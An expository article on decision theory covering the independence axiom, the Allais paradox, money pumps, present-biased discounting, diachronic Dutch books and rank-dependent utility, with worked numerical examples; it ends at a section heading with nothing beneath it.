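# Dynamic inconsistency, sure loss and the independence axiom

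## Lotteries, decision trees and the independence axiom

In decision theory, an agent is *dynamically inconsistent* when it prefers one plan at the outset but a different one after time has passed or it has learned something. A trader who knows no more than the agent can sometimes exploit this with a series of offers that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off whatever happens. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have used such losses to argue about the *independence axiom*, the most disputed of the four conditions behind expected utility theory. If agents who violate the axiom are open to such losses, that looks like a reason to call their preferences irrational. Critics reply that the losses depend on further assumptions about how an agent handles a sequence of choices.

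### Lotteries and expected utility

A *lottery* (philosophers often write *prospect*) is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A sure million dollars is also a lottery, with a single outcome of probability 1. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book in defence of expected utility theory, takes a final outcome to be a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. If someone would mind getting nothing far more after turning down a sure million than otherwise, then "nothing" and "nothing after turning down a million" are two different outcomes, and a table of dollar prizes doesn't distinguish them.

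Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. The *mixture* ApC gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p. If A is $10 for sure, C is a fair coin toss between $10 and nothing, and p is one half, then ApC gives $10 with probability three quarters. Describing ApC by this overall probability alone assumes *reduction*, which means that the agent values a lottery played in stages the same as the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. Reduction is a technicality in the classical theory, but it becomes a substantive assumption when the stages happen at different times.

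An agent maximises *expected utility* if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ),

where the o's are the possible outcomes of L and the p's their probabilities. Take an agent with utilities 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1M and $5M. A coin toss between $5M and nothing has expected utility 1, so this agent finds it exactly as good as a sure million, even though the toss pays $2.5M on average. Ordinary caution about money therefore fits inside the theory. The shape of u takes care of it.

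Why a weighted average, though, and not some rule that also looks at the spread of outcomes, or at the worst one? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in the 1940s, by deriving the average from four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
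- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of them is worse.
- Independence: if A is preferred to B, then ApC is preferred to BpC, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

Their theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some function u represents them as maximising expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. So anyone who rejects expected utility has to reject an axiom. They often reject independence, because it lets each outcome contribute to the total separately from the others.

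### What independence amounts to

We can think of a biased coin as deciding the outcome of either mixture. If it lands tails, the agent gets C, whichever mixture it chose. If it lands heads, the agent gets A from ApC or B from the other mixture, and it prefers A. The choice makes a difference only when the coin lands heads, so the agent should prefer ApC. An outcome that both mixtures give with the same probability should not affect the choice between them.

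The corresponding rule fails for ordinary goods. A diner can prefer red wine to white and still prefer white wine with fish to red wine with fish, because the wine and the fish are consumed together and affect each other. Only one branch of a lottery occurs, however, so whoever gets C does not also get A. Defenders of independence rely heavily on this difference. Their opponents answer that a merely possible outcome can still affect how good an actual one is, or how risky the whole lottery is.

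Gustafsson distinguishes several strengths of the axiom. On the *weak* version, if A is preferred to B, then BpC is not preferred to ApC. On the *strong* version, the one in the list above, ApC must be strictly preferred to BpC. An agent who judges lotteries only by their worst possible outcome satisfies the weak version but violates the strong one. It prefers $10 to $5, but if each is replaced by an even chance of that amount or nothing, it becomes indifferent, since the worst outcome is now the same. Such violations are harder to exploit than reversals of preference, but the difference between the versions still matters, because Gustafsson also reports that the weak version together with the other three axioms is not enough to yield expected utility theory.

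All of this presupposes known probabilities. For cases where the probabilities aren't known, such as elections and horse races, the statistician Leonard Savage stated a counterpart in terms of events, the *sure-thing principle*, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). He introduced it with a businessman considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was. So he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage thought hardly any other principle outside logic was so readily accepted.

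Savage's formal postulate, P2, differs from his story of the businessman. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that the businessman compares two acts while the postulate involves four, and that the story illustrates *dominance*, the principle that an act that does better in every case is better. They illustrate P2 with a race between horses A, B and C. In the first pair of bets, one pays $100 if A wins and the other pays $100 if B wins. In the second pair, one pays $100 if A or C wins and the other pays $100 if B or C wins. Within each pair, both bets pay the same if C wins. By P2, then, someone who prefers the bet on A to the bet on B must also prefer the bet on A-or-C to the bet on B-or-C.

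Pawitan and Lee treat P2 as equivalent to independence when the probabilities are known. Hammond and Zank (2013), in *Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty*, likewise pair independence for known probabilities with the sure-thing principle for other cases. The difference between P2 and dominance matters because people who reject independence can still accept dominance. Gustafsson notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends preferences that violate independence but accepts a strong dominance principle for lotteries, so the businessman example does not show that she is wrong.

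### The Allais lotteries

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. Savage's way of laying it out is the clearest. Imagine a hundred numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn at random, and four lotteries that attach prizes to them. (Savage used prizes of $500,000 and $2.5M; the larger sums here are the ones now usual.)

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
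| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. The usual explanation is that L1 guarantees a fortune, and a chance at a larger one does not make up for even a small risk of getting nothing. With L3 and L4, nothing is the likely result either way, and the chances of winning are similar (11% with L3 and 10% with L4), so one may as well try for the bigger prize.

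Without the last column (tickets 12–100), L1 is identical to L3, and L2 is identical to L4. That column pays the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4. So if payoffs shared by both options do not matter, a person who takes L1 over L2 should take L3 over L4.

The same conflict shows up in the utilities. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Preferring L1 to L2 means

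u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0), which simplifies to 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

Preferring L4 to L3 means

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0), which simplifies to 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

No utilities satisfy both conditions, so no degree of caution about money leads the agent to choose both L1 and L4. With utilities 0, 1 and 2, the agent chooses L2 (expected utility 1.09 against 1) and L4 (0.20 against 0.11). A much more cautious agent, with utilities 0, 1 and 1.05, chooses L1 (1 against 0.995) and L3 (0.11 against 0.105).

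An agent who chooses L1 over L2 and L4 over L3 violates even the weak version of independence, unless it is indifferent between two simpler lotteries, A and B. Let A be $1M for sure, and let B be a draw from eleven tickets, ten of which pay $5M and one nothing. With p = 0.11, L1 and L2 are A and B mixed with a sure million, while L3 and L4 are A and B mixed with a sure nothing. If the agent prefers A to B, its choice of L4 over L3 reverses that preference. If it prefers B to A, its choice of L1 over L2 does. As Gustafsson observes, an agent who is exactly indifferent between A and B violates neither the weak nor the strong version, since both start from a strict preference. Such an agent must still break one of the four axioms, because together they guarantee a utility function and no utility function fits these choices.

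Savage had the Allais preferences when he first saw the example, and he admitted that they continued to attract him. He then reasoned about the tickets much as above. If a ticket from 12 to 100 is drawn, his choice makes no difference, so he should consider only tickets 1–11, where the two decisions are the same. He preferred the sure sum to the draw, so he switched from L4 to L3 and felt that he had corrected an error. But he did not think everyone had to react this way. He wrote that someone who keeps the Allais preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle.

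Appeals to intuition can do little more to settle the disagreement. One person considers a column of the table irrelevant, another sees that it determines whether a sure million is on offer, and neither has made a logical error. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds coloured balls in unknown proportions, leads to a similar disagreement over the sure-thing principle. A different kind of argument would have to show that the Allais preferences do harm by the agent's own standards, which requires the choices to be made over time.

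### Trees, plans and dynamic consistency

Savage's framework does not represent time. His ideal agent makes a single decision that provides for every contingency. A *decision tree*, by contrast, is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. It branches at *choice points*, usually drawn as squares, where the agent picks the branch, and at *chance points*, usually drawn as circles, where each branch has a given probability. Each path through the tree ends in a final outcome.

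The Allais tickets form a small decision tree that starts with a chance point. With probability 0.89 the ticket is between 12 and 100, and the agent gets nothing. With probability 0.11 it is between 1 and 11. In that case the agent reaches a choice point, knowing only that the ticket is in this range, and can take either A, the sure million, or B, the eleven-ticket draw.

A *plan* specifies what to choose at every choice point that the agent may reach. This tree has two plans: "take the million if I get that far" and "take the draw if I get that far". Their overall probabilities are those of L3 and L4 respectively. If the agent also had a choice between two prizes on the other branch, there would be four plans, and the number grows quickly as choice points are added.

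The agent can now compare the same two plans at two moments. At the start it compares L3 with L4, and at the choice point it compares A with B. *Dynamic consistency* means that the plan preferred at the start is still preferred at every later choice point it leads to. An agent that prefers L4 at the start but the sure million at the choice point is dynamically inconsistent, even if its tastes have not changed and it has only learned that the ticket is a low one.

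What such an agent does depends on how it plans. Under *naive choice*, it starts on the plan that now looks best without asking whether it will keep to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Ulysses, who has to sail past the sirens. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation, or he can sail unbound and choose later between sailing on and staying. His favourite plan is to sail unbound, hear the song and go home. A naive Ulysses sets out on that plan but ends up spending the rest of his life on the island, the outcome he had ranked last. Gustafsson distinguishes naive choice, where the agent considers all the plans, from *myopic* choice, where it treats each decision as if it were the only one it would ever make.

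### Sure losses and money pumps

Ending up with a plan that one ranked low at the start is unfortunate, but it may turn out well by luck. A *sure loss* is worse, because in every possible state the agent gets less than some other available plan would have given him. Suppose one plan pays $10 on heads and $20 on tails, and another pays $9 and $19. An agent who could have had the first plan but ends up with the second suffers a sure loss, even though he gains money, because he gets $1 less than he could have had whichever way the coin lands.

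A *money pump* is a sequence of offers, known to the agent in advance, that leads it to pay for what it could have kept for free. Gustafsson opens with a version of the oldest example, from a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. A new professor holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because that pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it has more prestige, and he prefers the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean swaps one contract for the next, charging $20 each time. After three swaps, the professor holds the contract he started with and is $60 poorer.

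The professor's preferences are cyclic, so the axiom he violates is transitivity, but money pumps against violations of independence have the same components. One is that the agent must be willing to pay something for each swap. Gustafsson secures this with a separate assumption that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another will still prefer it after some small deduction. Without this assumption, an agent could avoid every pump by never paying.

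For the pump to be fair, the trader must also know nothing that the agent doesn't. A trader who has already seen the coin land tails can sell a bet on heads even to a perfectly consistent agent. The buyer loses because he knew less, so his loss is no evidence about his preferences. For the same reason, the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance. In the story, the professor doesn't. If he knew that exactly three offers were coming, he could reason backwards from the last, see where the second swap would lead, and stop after the first with the assistant professorship, which he prefers to his original contract. The simplest pump therefore fails against an agent with foresight, and a compelling one must get the agent to pay even when he foresees every offer.

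## Preferences that shift with time or with faulty learning

Independence constrains an agent's preferences at a single moment. An agent can satisfy it every day and still pay a trader for nothing if its preferences on one day conflict with its preferences on another. In a survey of the economics of changing utility functions, Shefrin (2025) applies the term "dynamically inconsistent" both to people who keep putting a task off until tomorrow and to people who abandon a plan about risks as the risks play out. Procrastination is the simpler case because it involves no chance events.

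### Discounting from a moving present

The economist Robert Strotz analysed it first. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a consumer with a fixed stock to use up between dates 0 and T, who correctly foresees all future desires and means. At each moment τ the consumer ranks whole consumption plans by

∫ λ(t − τ)·u(C(t), t) dt, taken from 0 to T,

where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the utility it gives at that date, and λ is a *discount function*, the weight of utility at a distance of t − τ from the present. Strotz illustrates the role of distance with a glass of champagne on 26 September. If someone looks forward to it because that day is his birthday, the reason belongs in u and does not change as the day approaches. If he cares less about it because the day is far off, its weight depends on λ and will probably rise.

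The best plan makes the discounted marginal utility of consumption the same at every date, since otherwise the consumer could gain by moving some consumption from one date to another. How much he plans to consume at a future date s rather than at another date t therefore depends on the ratio of λ(s − τ) to λ(t − τ). As time passes, s − τ and t − τ shrink by the same amount, and the old plan remains best only if the ratio stays the same for every pair of dates. Only exponential functions, λ(t) = kᵗ, have this property, because each further unit of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. A consumer who discounts exponentially gives 1958 the same importance relative to 1957 whether he is deciding in 1956 or in 1957, so in 1957 he still prefers the plan he made in 1956.

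With any other discount function, the consumer generally starts on a plan and then departs from it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz supposed that most people are born with discount functions that give too much weight to the near future. He cited the US Army's custom of offering volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which attracted men who wanted the security of the army, but not right away. People who notice this tendency may *precommit*, closing off later options even if they lose something by it, or they may plan around it, as in sophisticated choice. Strotz took his annual salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although nine would have let him earn interest.

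### Present bias and how to exploit it

A simple formula captures the pull of the present. Under *present-biased* (or *quasi-hyperbolic*) discounting, an agent at date t values a stream of consumption at

u(cₜ) + β·[δ·u(cₜ₊₁) + δ²·u(cₜ₊₂) + δ³·u(cₜ₊₃) + …].

Here δ is the discount factor for each period of delay, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, is an extra discount factor applied to all future utility. With β = 1, the agent discounts exponentially. When β is less than 1, the agent is dynamically inconsistent, as Backus, Routledge and Zin (2004) note in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, which swaps the two letters. At date t, utility at t + 2 counts δ times as much as utility at t + 1, because β applies to both. At date t + 1, β applies only to the later utility, which now counts βδ times as much as the earlier one.

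Suppose that β = ½ and δ = 1, that a period is a day, and that utility equals dollars. The agent then values a dollar today at a dollar and a dollar on any later day at fifty cents. It holds a claim to $100 on day 30, which is worth $50 to it today. A claim to $110 on day 31 is worth $55, so the agent will pay a trader up to $5 to swap the first claim for the second. On day 30, the $100 claim is worth its full $100, while the $110 is still a day away and worth $55. The agent will now pay up to $45 to swap back. If the trader charges $4 for the first swap and $40 for the second, the agent ends up with its original $100, less $44 in fees.

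The trader knew nothing that the agent did not know, and no chance event occurred. If we add lotteries over dated payments and the agent values them by their expected discounted dollars, its preferences satisfy independence on day 0 and again on day 30. An agent that discounts exponentially would never pay both fees, because it pays the first only if 110δ is greater than 100 and the second only if 110δ is less than 100.

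An agent that foresees the second trade will refuse the first, because the fee would buy nothing. But foresight can also cost the agent money. Suppose it already has the right to choose, on day 30, between $100 that day and $110 on day 31, and it predicts that it will take the $100. Today it values that $100 at $50 and the later $110 at $55, so it will pay up to $5 to have the earlier option removed. It then receives the $110 on day 31, but it could have had the same amount without the fee by waiting.

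Strotz did not consider this kind of payment irrational. He described the individual over time as an infinity of individuals and compared them to brothers who share an estate. The oldest decides how to divide each year's income, and every year the oldest dies. The current head of the family knows that his successor will have different favourites, so he may put the money in an irrevocable trust. If that comparison is right, the agent pays the fee because his present and future selves have conflicting interests, and it is not obvious that either self has made a mistake.

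### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Strotz's result assumes that the discount function stays the same and merely moves along with the present. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, brings this assumption into the open by distinguishing three properties that preferences between dated payments may have:

- Stationarity: moving both payments by the same amount of time, while the day of evaluation stays fixed, does not change the preference.
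- Time invariance: moving both payments and the day of evaluation by the same amount does not change it.
- Time consistency: moving only the day of evaluation does not change it. This is dynamic consistency applied to dated payments.

Any two of the properties imply the third, because each of the moves is a combination of the other two. For example, moving both payments thirty days later is the same as moving the payments and the day of evaluation thirty days later, then moving the day of evaluation back to its original date.

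The present-biased agent is time invariant, since on any day it prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. It is not stationary, because today it prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30. So it cannot be time consistent either.

Without time invariance, preferences can satisfy either stationarity or time consistency without satisfying the other. Someone who cares about champagne only on his birthday, the 26th, prefers one glass on the 26th to two on the 25th, but not one glass on the 27th to two on the 26th. This violates stationarity, but he wants the same thing in August as on the day itself, so a trader cannot profit by trading the glasses back and forth with him. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who uses an example with wine, finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity.

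The opposite case is an agent that always discounts exponentially, but at a rate that changes over time. Suppose its daily discount factor is 0.95 on day 0 and 0.85 on day 30. On day 0 it prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30, because 110 × 0.95 is 104.5. On day 30 it values the $110 at $93.50 and prefers the $100. Its preferences are stationary on both days, but it still pays to swap the $100 for the $110 on day 0 (though less than a dollar) and pays again to swap back on day 30. Exponential discounting therefore protects an agent only as long as the rate stays constant.

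Halevy looked for these patterns among first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. In week 0, the students stated how much they would need in a week's time to give up $100 now, and how much they would need in week 5 to give up $100 in week 4. In week 4, when that $100 had become immediate, they answered the second question again. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 48% gave the same answer both times, or about 60% if differences of a dollar are ignored. Of the 61 who changed their answer, 25 had stationary preferences in week 0, so their answers that week showed no sign of their later inconsistency. Only 3 of the 117 were both present-biased and time invariant, as the standard formula assumes. In a second run with 59 students, 5 were.

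As Halevy suggests, some of the students who changed their answers may have been short of cash in one of the weeks. A student who needs money sooner than she expected has learned something new, and it would be harsh to call her inconsistent. Strotz's consumer, by contrast, deviates from his plan even though all his expectations come true. The experiment is therefore better evidence that present bias is not the only reason plans change than it is for any particular rate of inconsistency.

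### Changes of taste

Preferences can also reverse when nobody is discounting anything. Ulysses, in the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prefers sailing home to staying with the sirens until he hears them sing. (Strotz took his epigraph from this episode of the *Odyssey*: Ulysses orders his crew to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go.)

The economist Peter Hammond gave a more ordinary example in 1976, the *potential addict*, which Lotito sets out as a decision tree in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. A man decides whether to try an addictive drug. His first preference is to take it while it is harmless and then stop, his second is never to take it, and his last is to become an addict. If he starts, he can later stop or continue, but by then the drug has changed his preferences and he would rather continue. Under naive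 choice he starts, intending to stop, and ends up with the outcome he ranked last. If he predicts his later choice, he sees that he will not stop in time, so he never starts. Lotito notes that Hammond's analysis no longer distinguishes between tastes that change by themselves and tastes that the agent's own acts change, because the reversal causes the trouble either way.

Neither story contains a lottery, so the preferences in them can't violate independence. A trader could still profit. If stopping requires a place in a clinic, the naive man will pay for one before his first dose and, once addicted, pay again to give it up.

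In both examples the earlier preferences are plainly the ones to trust, but this isn't true of changes of taste in general. Someone who pays at twenty to exchange an inherited piano for a motorcycle, and pays at fifty to exchange it back, is also two fees poorer. Few people would conclude that either taste was irrational, or that his taste should never have changed.

### Learning and the diachronic Dutch book

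An agent whose tastes never change can still suffer a sure loss if it revises its probabilities in the wrong way. This can happen even if, at every moment, its probabilities obey the laws of probability and it uses them to maximise expected dollars.

The standard rule for revising probabilities is *conditionalisation*. Under this rule, an agent that learns E, and nothing more, should set its new probability for A equal to its old P(A given E), the probability of A on the supposition that E is true. P(A given E) is the probability of A and E together divided by the probability of E. The usual argument for the rule relies on a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable but that together lose money whatever happens. The book is *diachronic* when the bookmaker offers the bets at different times. According to Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), David Lewis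 proved that every other updating rule exposes an agent to such a book. Paul Teller published the proof in 1973, crediting Lewis, whose own version appeared only in 1999.

Take an agent that gives E a probability of ½ and A a probability of 0.6 given E, but that will hold A at only 0.4 once it has learned E. The agent and the bookmaker both know this. At the start the bookmaker sells it two bets:

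- A $1 bet on A, conditional on E, for $0.60. It pays $1 if A and E are both true, and the bookmaker refunds the price if E is false.
- A $0.20 bet on E, for $0.10.

Both are exactly fair by the agent's probabilities. If E turns out to be true, the agent now values its bet on A at $0.40, and the bookmaker buys it back at that price.

| | E is true | E is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on A | −$0.60 + $0.40 = −$0.20 | $0 (refund) |
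| Bet on E | −$0.10 + $0.20 = +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Without the second bet, the agent would lose $0.20 if E is true and break even otherwise. The second bet spreads that loss across both cases. In general, the sure loss equals the gap between the two probabilities for A multiplied by the probability of E, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. If the agent were going to assign A a probability of 0.8 instead, the bookmaker would take the opposite side of every bet. Fair bets only leave the agent indifferent, but the bookmaker can make each of the three trades two cents more attractive and still win at least four cents.

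Isaac Levi and, later, Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, objected that an agent who sees the loss coming should turn down the first bets. That defeats this particular book, but the agent is still open to a sure loss. Suppose the bookmaker announces that, if E is true, he will offer to buy a $1 bet on A from the agent for slightly more than $0.40. The agent knows that it would accept. By its present probabilities, the sale would cost it almost $0.20 on average if E is true, and so almost $0.10 on average overall. Like the present-biased agent, it would therefore pay a fee now, say $0.05, for a promise that the bookmaker won't make the offer, in this case to keep itself from acting on the belief it would have if E is true. Whatever happens, it is then $0.05 worse off than if it had paid nothing and refused the offer.

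Conversely, Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that a bookmaker who knows no more than an agent that conditionalises cannot make such a book against it. Suppose the agent accepts only bets with an expected value of at least zero at the time. After it learns E, its probabilities are its old probabilities given E, so any bet it then accepts already had an expected value of at least zero, given E, at the start. The same holds for anything else it might learn, so averaging over all the possibilities gives the whole package of bets an expected value of at least zero from the start. A package that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value.

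In *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, Hellman and Pintér (2024) start instead from what the agent would believe after each thing it might learn, and ask which initial beliefs then avoid a money pump. They prove that only weighted averages of the possible later beliefs do. The agent in Lewis's book begins with probabilities of 0.3 for E with A, 0.2 for E without A, and 0.5 for not-E. After learning E it will have 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and after learning not-E it will have 0, 0 and 1. Its initial beliefs make E with A more likely than E without A, which no weighted average of these later beliefs does. If it conditionalised, it would have 0.6, 0.4 and 0 after learning E, and an equal weighting would give back 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Hellman and Pintér also show that it is not enough for the initial probability of every event to lie between the lowest and highest probabilities the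 agent might later give it, a condition that the exploitable beliefs here meet.

Conditionalisation and dynamic consistency are very nearly the same requirement for an agent that maximises expected utility both before and after it learns something. Paolo Ghirardato proved in 2002 that, under some regularity conditions, they are equivalent for information that tells the agent which of several mutually exclusive events has occurred. Noor and Yang build on his result in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (2026). They examine an agent that seems to violate conditionalisation because it does not fully believe what it is told about its evidence.

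Suppose A has probability 0.5, and a source states that a certain signal appears with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.3 if it is false. An agent that trusts the source and sees the signal raises its probability for A to 0.75. Another agent gives equal weight to the possibility that the signal appears half the time regardless of A, and it moves only to about 0.64. If the stated probabilities were 0.09 and 0.03, the trusting agent would still move to 0.75, because only their ratio affects its update. The distrustful agent would move to about 0.53, because seeing a signal that was supposed to be so unlikely makes it doubt the source. An onlooker who accepts the stated figures would think the distrustful agent is updating badly, but it is conditionalising on its own view of the source. Noor and Yang show that its preferences satisfy a version of the sure-thing principle whose violation would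 open it to exploitation. An agent that violated this condition could pay to swap one bet for another while unsure which of two processes had produced a signal, and then swap back for free whichever process it turned out to be. So a bookmaker can guarantee a profit only if the agent's own beliefs conflict with each other, and not merely because they differ from the stated probabilities.

### Unplanned changes of mind and the principle of reflection

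Lewis's bookmaker also has to know in advance how the agent will go wrong. If the agent had no plan and just ended up assigning A a probability of 0.4 after learning E, the bookmaker would not have known at the start whether to sell bets on A or buy them. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, pointed out in 1989 that no strategy guarantees a profit against such an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument shows at most that one should not plan to update by a different rule. Similarly, in the other cases, a trader may collect two fees when somebody's tastes change unexpectedly, but only by luck.

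Van Fraassen had earlier used a diachronic Dutch book to defend a more demanding condition, the *principle of reflection*, which says that you should defer to your future opinions. Supposing that you will later give A a probability of r, your probability for A now should be r. An agent that violates the principle is open to a series of bets much like Lewis's.

Yet there are often good reasons not to defer to one's later beliefs. Maher's example is a man who thinks there is an even chance that he will have ten drinks tonight. He is certain that the drinks would make him unfit to drive, and that they would also make him certain he was fit. A bookmaker can first sell him a bet that wins 2 units if he has the drinks and is unfit, loses 2 if he has them and is fit, and loses 1 if he doesn't have them. While sober, he expects to gain half a unit on average from this bet, so he takes it. If he does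 have the drinks, he will then accept a second bet that wins 1 unit if he is fit and loses 3 if he is not. In every case he ends up losing exactly 1 unit. Even so, his sober belief that drinking would impair his judgement was certainly not a mistake.

Other examples lead to the same conclusion. William Talbott's example involves only ordinary forgetting. Someone who ate spaghetti last night, and eats it about one night in ten, can expect that in a year she will assign a probability of only 0.1 to having eaten it on that date. That is hardly a reason for her to doubt it today. David Christensen imagines a drug that will convince its user within the hour that he can fly.

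If a sure loss shows that the careless learner is irrational, it seems to show the same of the sober drinker and the forgetful diner. In *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, Anna Mahtani asks whether we should therefore reject all such arguments, including Lewis's. Christensen was largely willing to do so. He observed that a bookmaker can make the same kind of profit from two people. If one assigns A a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, the bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on A from the second for $0.40 and sell it to the first for $0.60. Nobody infers that either person is irrational, or that they ought to agree. Why should one person at two times be under a stricter obligation?

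One answer is that a person who adopts an updating rule, unlike a pair of strangers, can have conflicting commitments at a single time. At the outset, the agent in Lewis's book thinks 0.6 is the right probability for A given E but plans to hold 0.4 after learning E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this tension as a real defect, though a less clear-cut inconsistency than breaking the laws of probability at a single time. It objects to Christensen that dismissing every loss across time would excuse this agent as well as the drinker. Briggs (2009) similarly distinguishes the agent's incoherence from the drinker's self-doubt. Mahtani agrees that the distinction is worth looking for but argues that Briggs's test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence.

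Rescorla tries to separate the cases by how the bookmaker carries out the bets. Lewis's bookmaker only has to find out whether E is true. In the book against reflection, he has to find out what the agent now believes, and he can get that wrong. If he mistakes the drunk man's confidence for sober caution, he will hold back the second bet, and a man who is unfit to drive will come away with 2 units. So Rescorla denies that people who violate reflection face a *sure* loss. The argument is correct about the bets, but it seems to pick out the wrong difference between the cases. If the bookmaker could read beliefs perfectly, the drinker would lose every time, but he would be no less reasonable. A more important difference is that the planner can avoid the loss by choosing a better rule, and by his present standards he gives up nothing by doing so. The drinker already has the right opinion about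 his later judgement and can avoid the loss only by not drinking or not betting.

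## How a violation of independence reverses a plan and leads to a sure loss

An agent can also reverse its plan when its tastes stay fixed and it learns correctly, by conditionalisation. If it always ranks lotteries by the same rule, and that rule violates independence, news about a chance event can be enough to make it prefer an option it had planned to turn down.

### A rule that weights probabilities

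We can compute expected utility in steps, starting from the worst outcome. For example, the Allais lottery L2 pays at least $1M with probability 0.99 and $5M with probability 0.10. If $0, $1M and $5M have utilities 0, 1 and 2, each step up adds one unit, so the expected utility is 0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.09, which equals the ordinary weighted average.

A *rank-dependent* rule keeps the steps but adjusts each probability before multiplying. In a set of lecture slides, Briggs, in *Risk*, puts such a rule next to expected utility and uses the square of the probability as the weight. If o₁, o₂, …, oₙ are the outcomes of a lottery L from worst to best, its value is

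V(L) = u(o₁) + P(o₂ or better)²·[u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + P(oₙ)²·[u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)].

Squaring leaves a certainty at 1 and shrinks every probability between 0 and 1, small ones proportionally more than large ones. A probability of 0.99 counts as about 0.98, but a probability of 0.10 counts as 0.01. The agent therefore counts the worst outcome in full and discounts any improvement on it that isn't certain. The economist John Quiggin proposed rules of this general form in 1982, and Buchak defends a version of them as rational. These rules satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity, so independence is the only one of the four axioms that they violate.

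For the four Allais lotteries, the rule gives these values:

| Lottery | Calculation with squared probabilities | Value | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1: $1M for sure | 1² × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2: 1% $0, 89% $1M, 10% $5M | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| L3: 89% $0, 11% $1M | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| L4: 90% $0, 10% $5M | 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, which are the Allais preferences.

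### Before and after the draw

The choice between L1 and L2 can also be spread over time. First, one of the hundred tickets is drawn from the urn. If its number is between 12 and 100, the agent gets $1M. If it is between 1 and 11 (event E), the agent chooses between A, the sure $1M, and B, the eleven-ticket draw for $5M. The plan "take A if E happens" has the same overall probabilities as L1, and the plan "take B if E happens" has the same as L2. Before the first draw, the agent values the first plan at 1 and the second at 0.9901, so it plans to take A.

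Suppose E happens. A is still worth 1, but B now gives $5M with probability 10/11, so B is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. The agent therefore takes B.

The reversal comes from how squaring changes what the agent gains and loses by choosing B. Before the draw, B lowers the agent's chance of getting at least $1M from 1 to 0.99, which squaring turns into a loss of 0.0199. In return, B offers a 10% chance of a further unit of utility, which the agent counts as only 0.01. After E, B lowers the chance of at least $1M to 10/11, a loss of about 0.17, but the chance of the further unit is also 10/11, which the agent counts as 0.83. The gain now outweighs the loss because squaring removes nine tenths of the chance of $5M when that chance is 10%, but only about a tenth of it when it is 10/11.

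An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities plans to take B and does take it. It prefers L2 before the draw, and after E it prefers B by about 1.82 to 1. The expected utility of a plan is 0.11 times the expected utility of what the agent will choose after E, plus 0.89 times the utility of a million. Both plans share the second term, so whatever the utilities, they differ by 0.11 times the difference between A and B, and the agent ranks the plans the same way it ranks A and B. The much more cautious agent with utilities 0, 1 and 1.05 also keeps to its plan, since it prefers the sure million after E as well (1 against about 0.95).

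The reversal depends on tickets 12–100 paying $1M. If they pay nothing, the two plans have the probabilities of L3 and L4, and the agent that squares probabilities plans to take B and then takes it. Its values for L3 and L4 are its values for A and B multiplied by 0.11², because the square of a product is the product of the squares. Choosing A gives the agent a certainty at the start only if the other tickets pay $1M, and the agent overvalues that certainty compared with its later choice.

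### A trader with two offers

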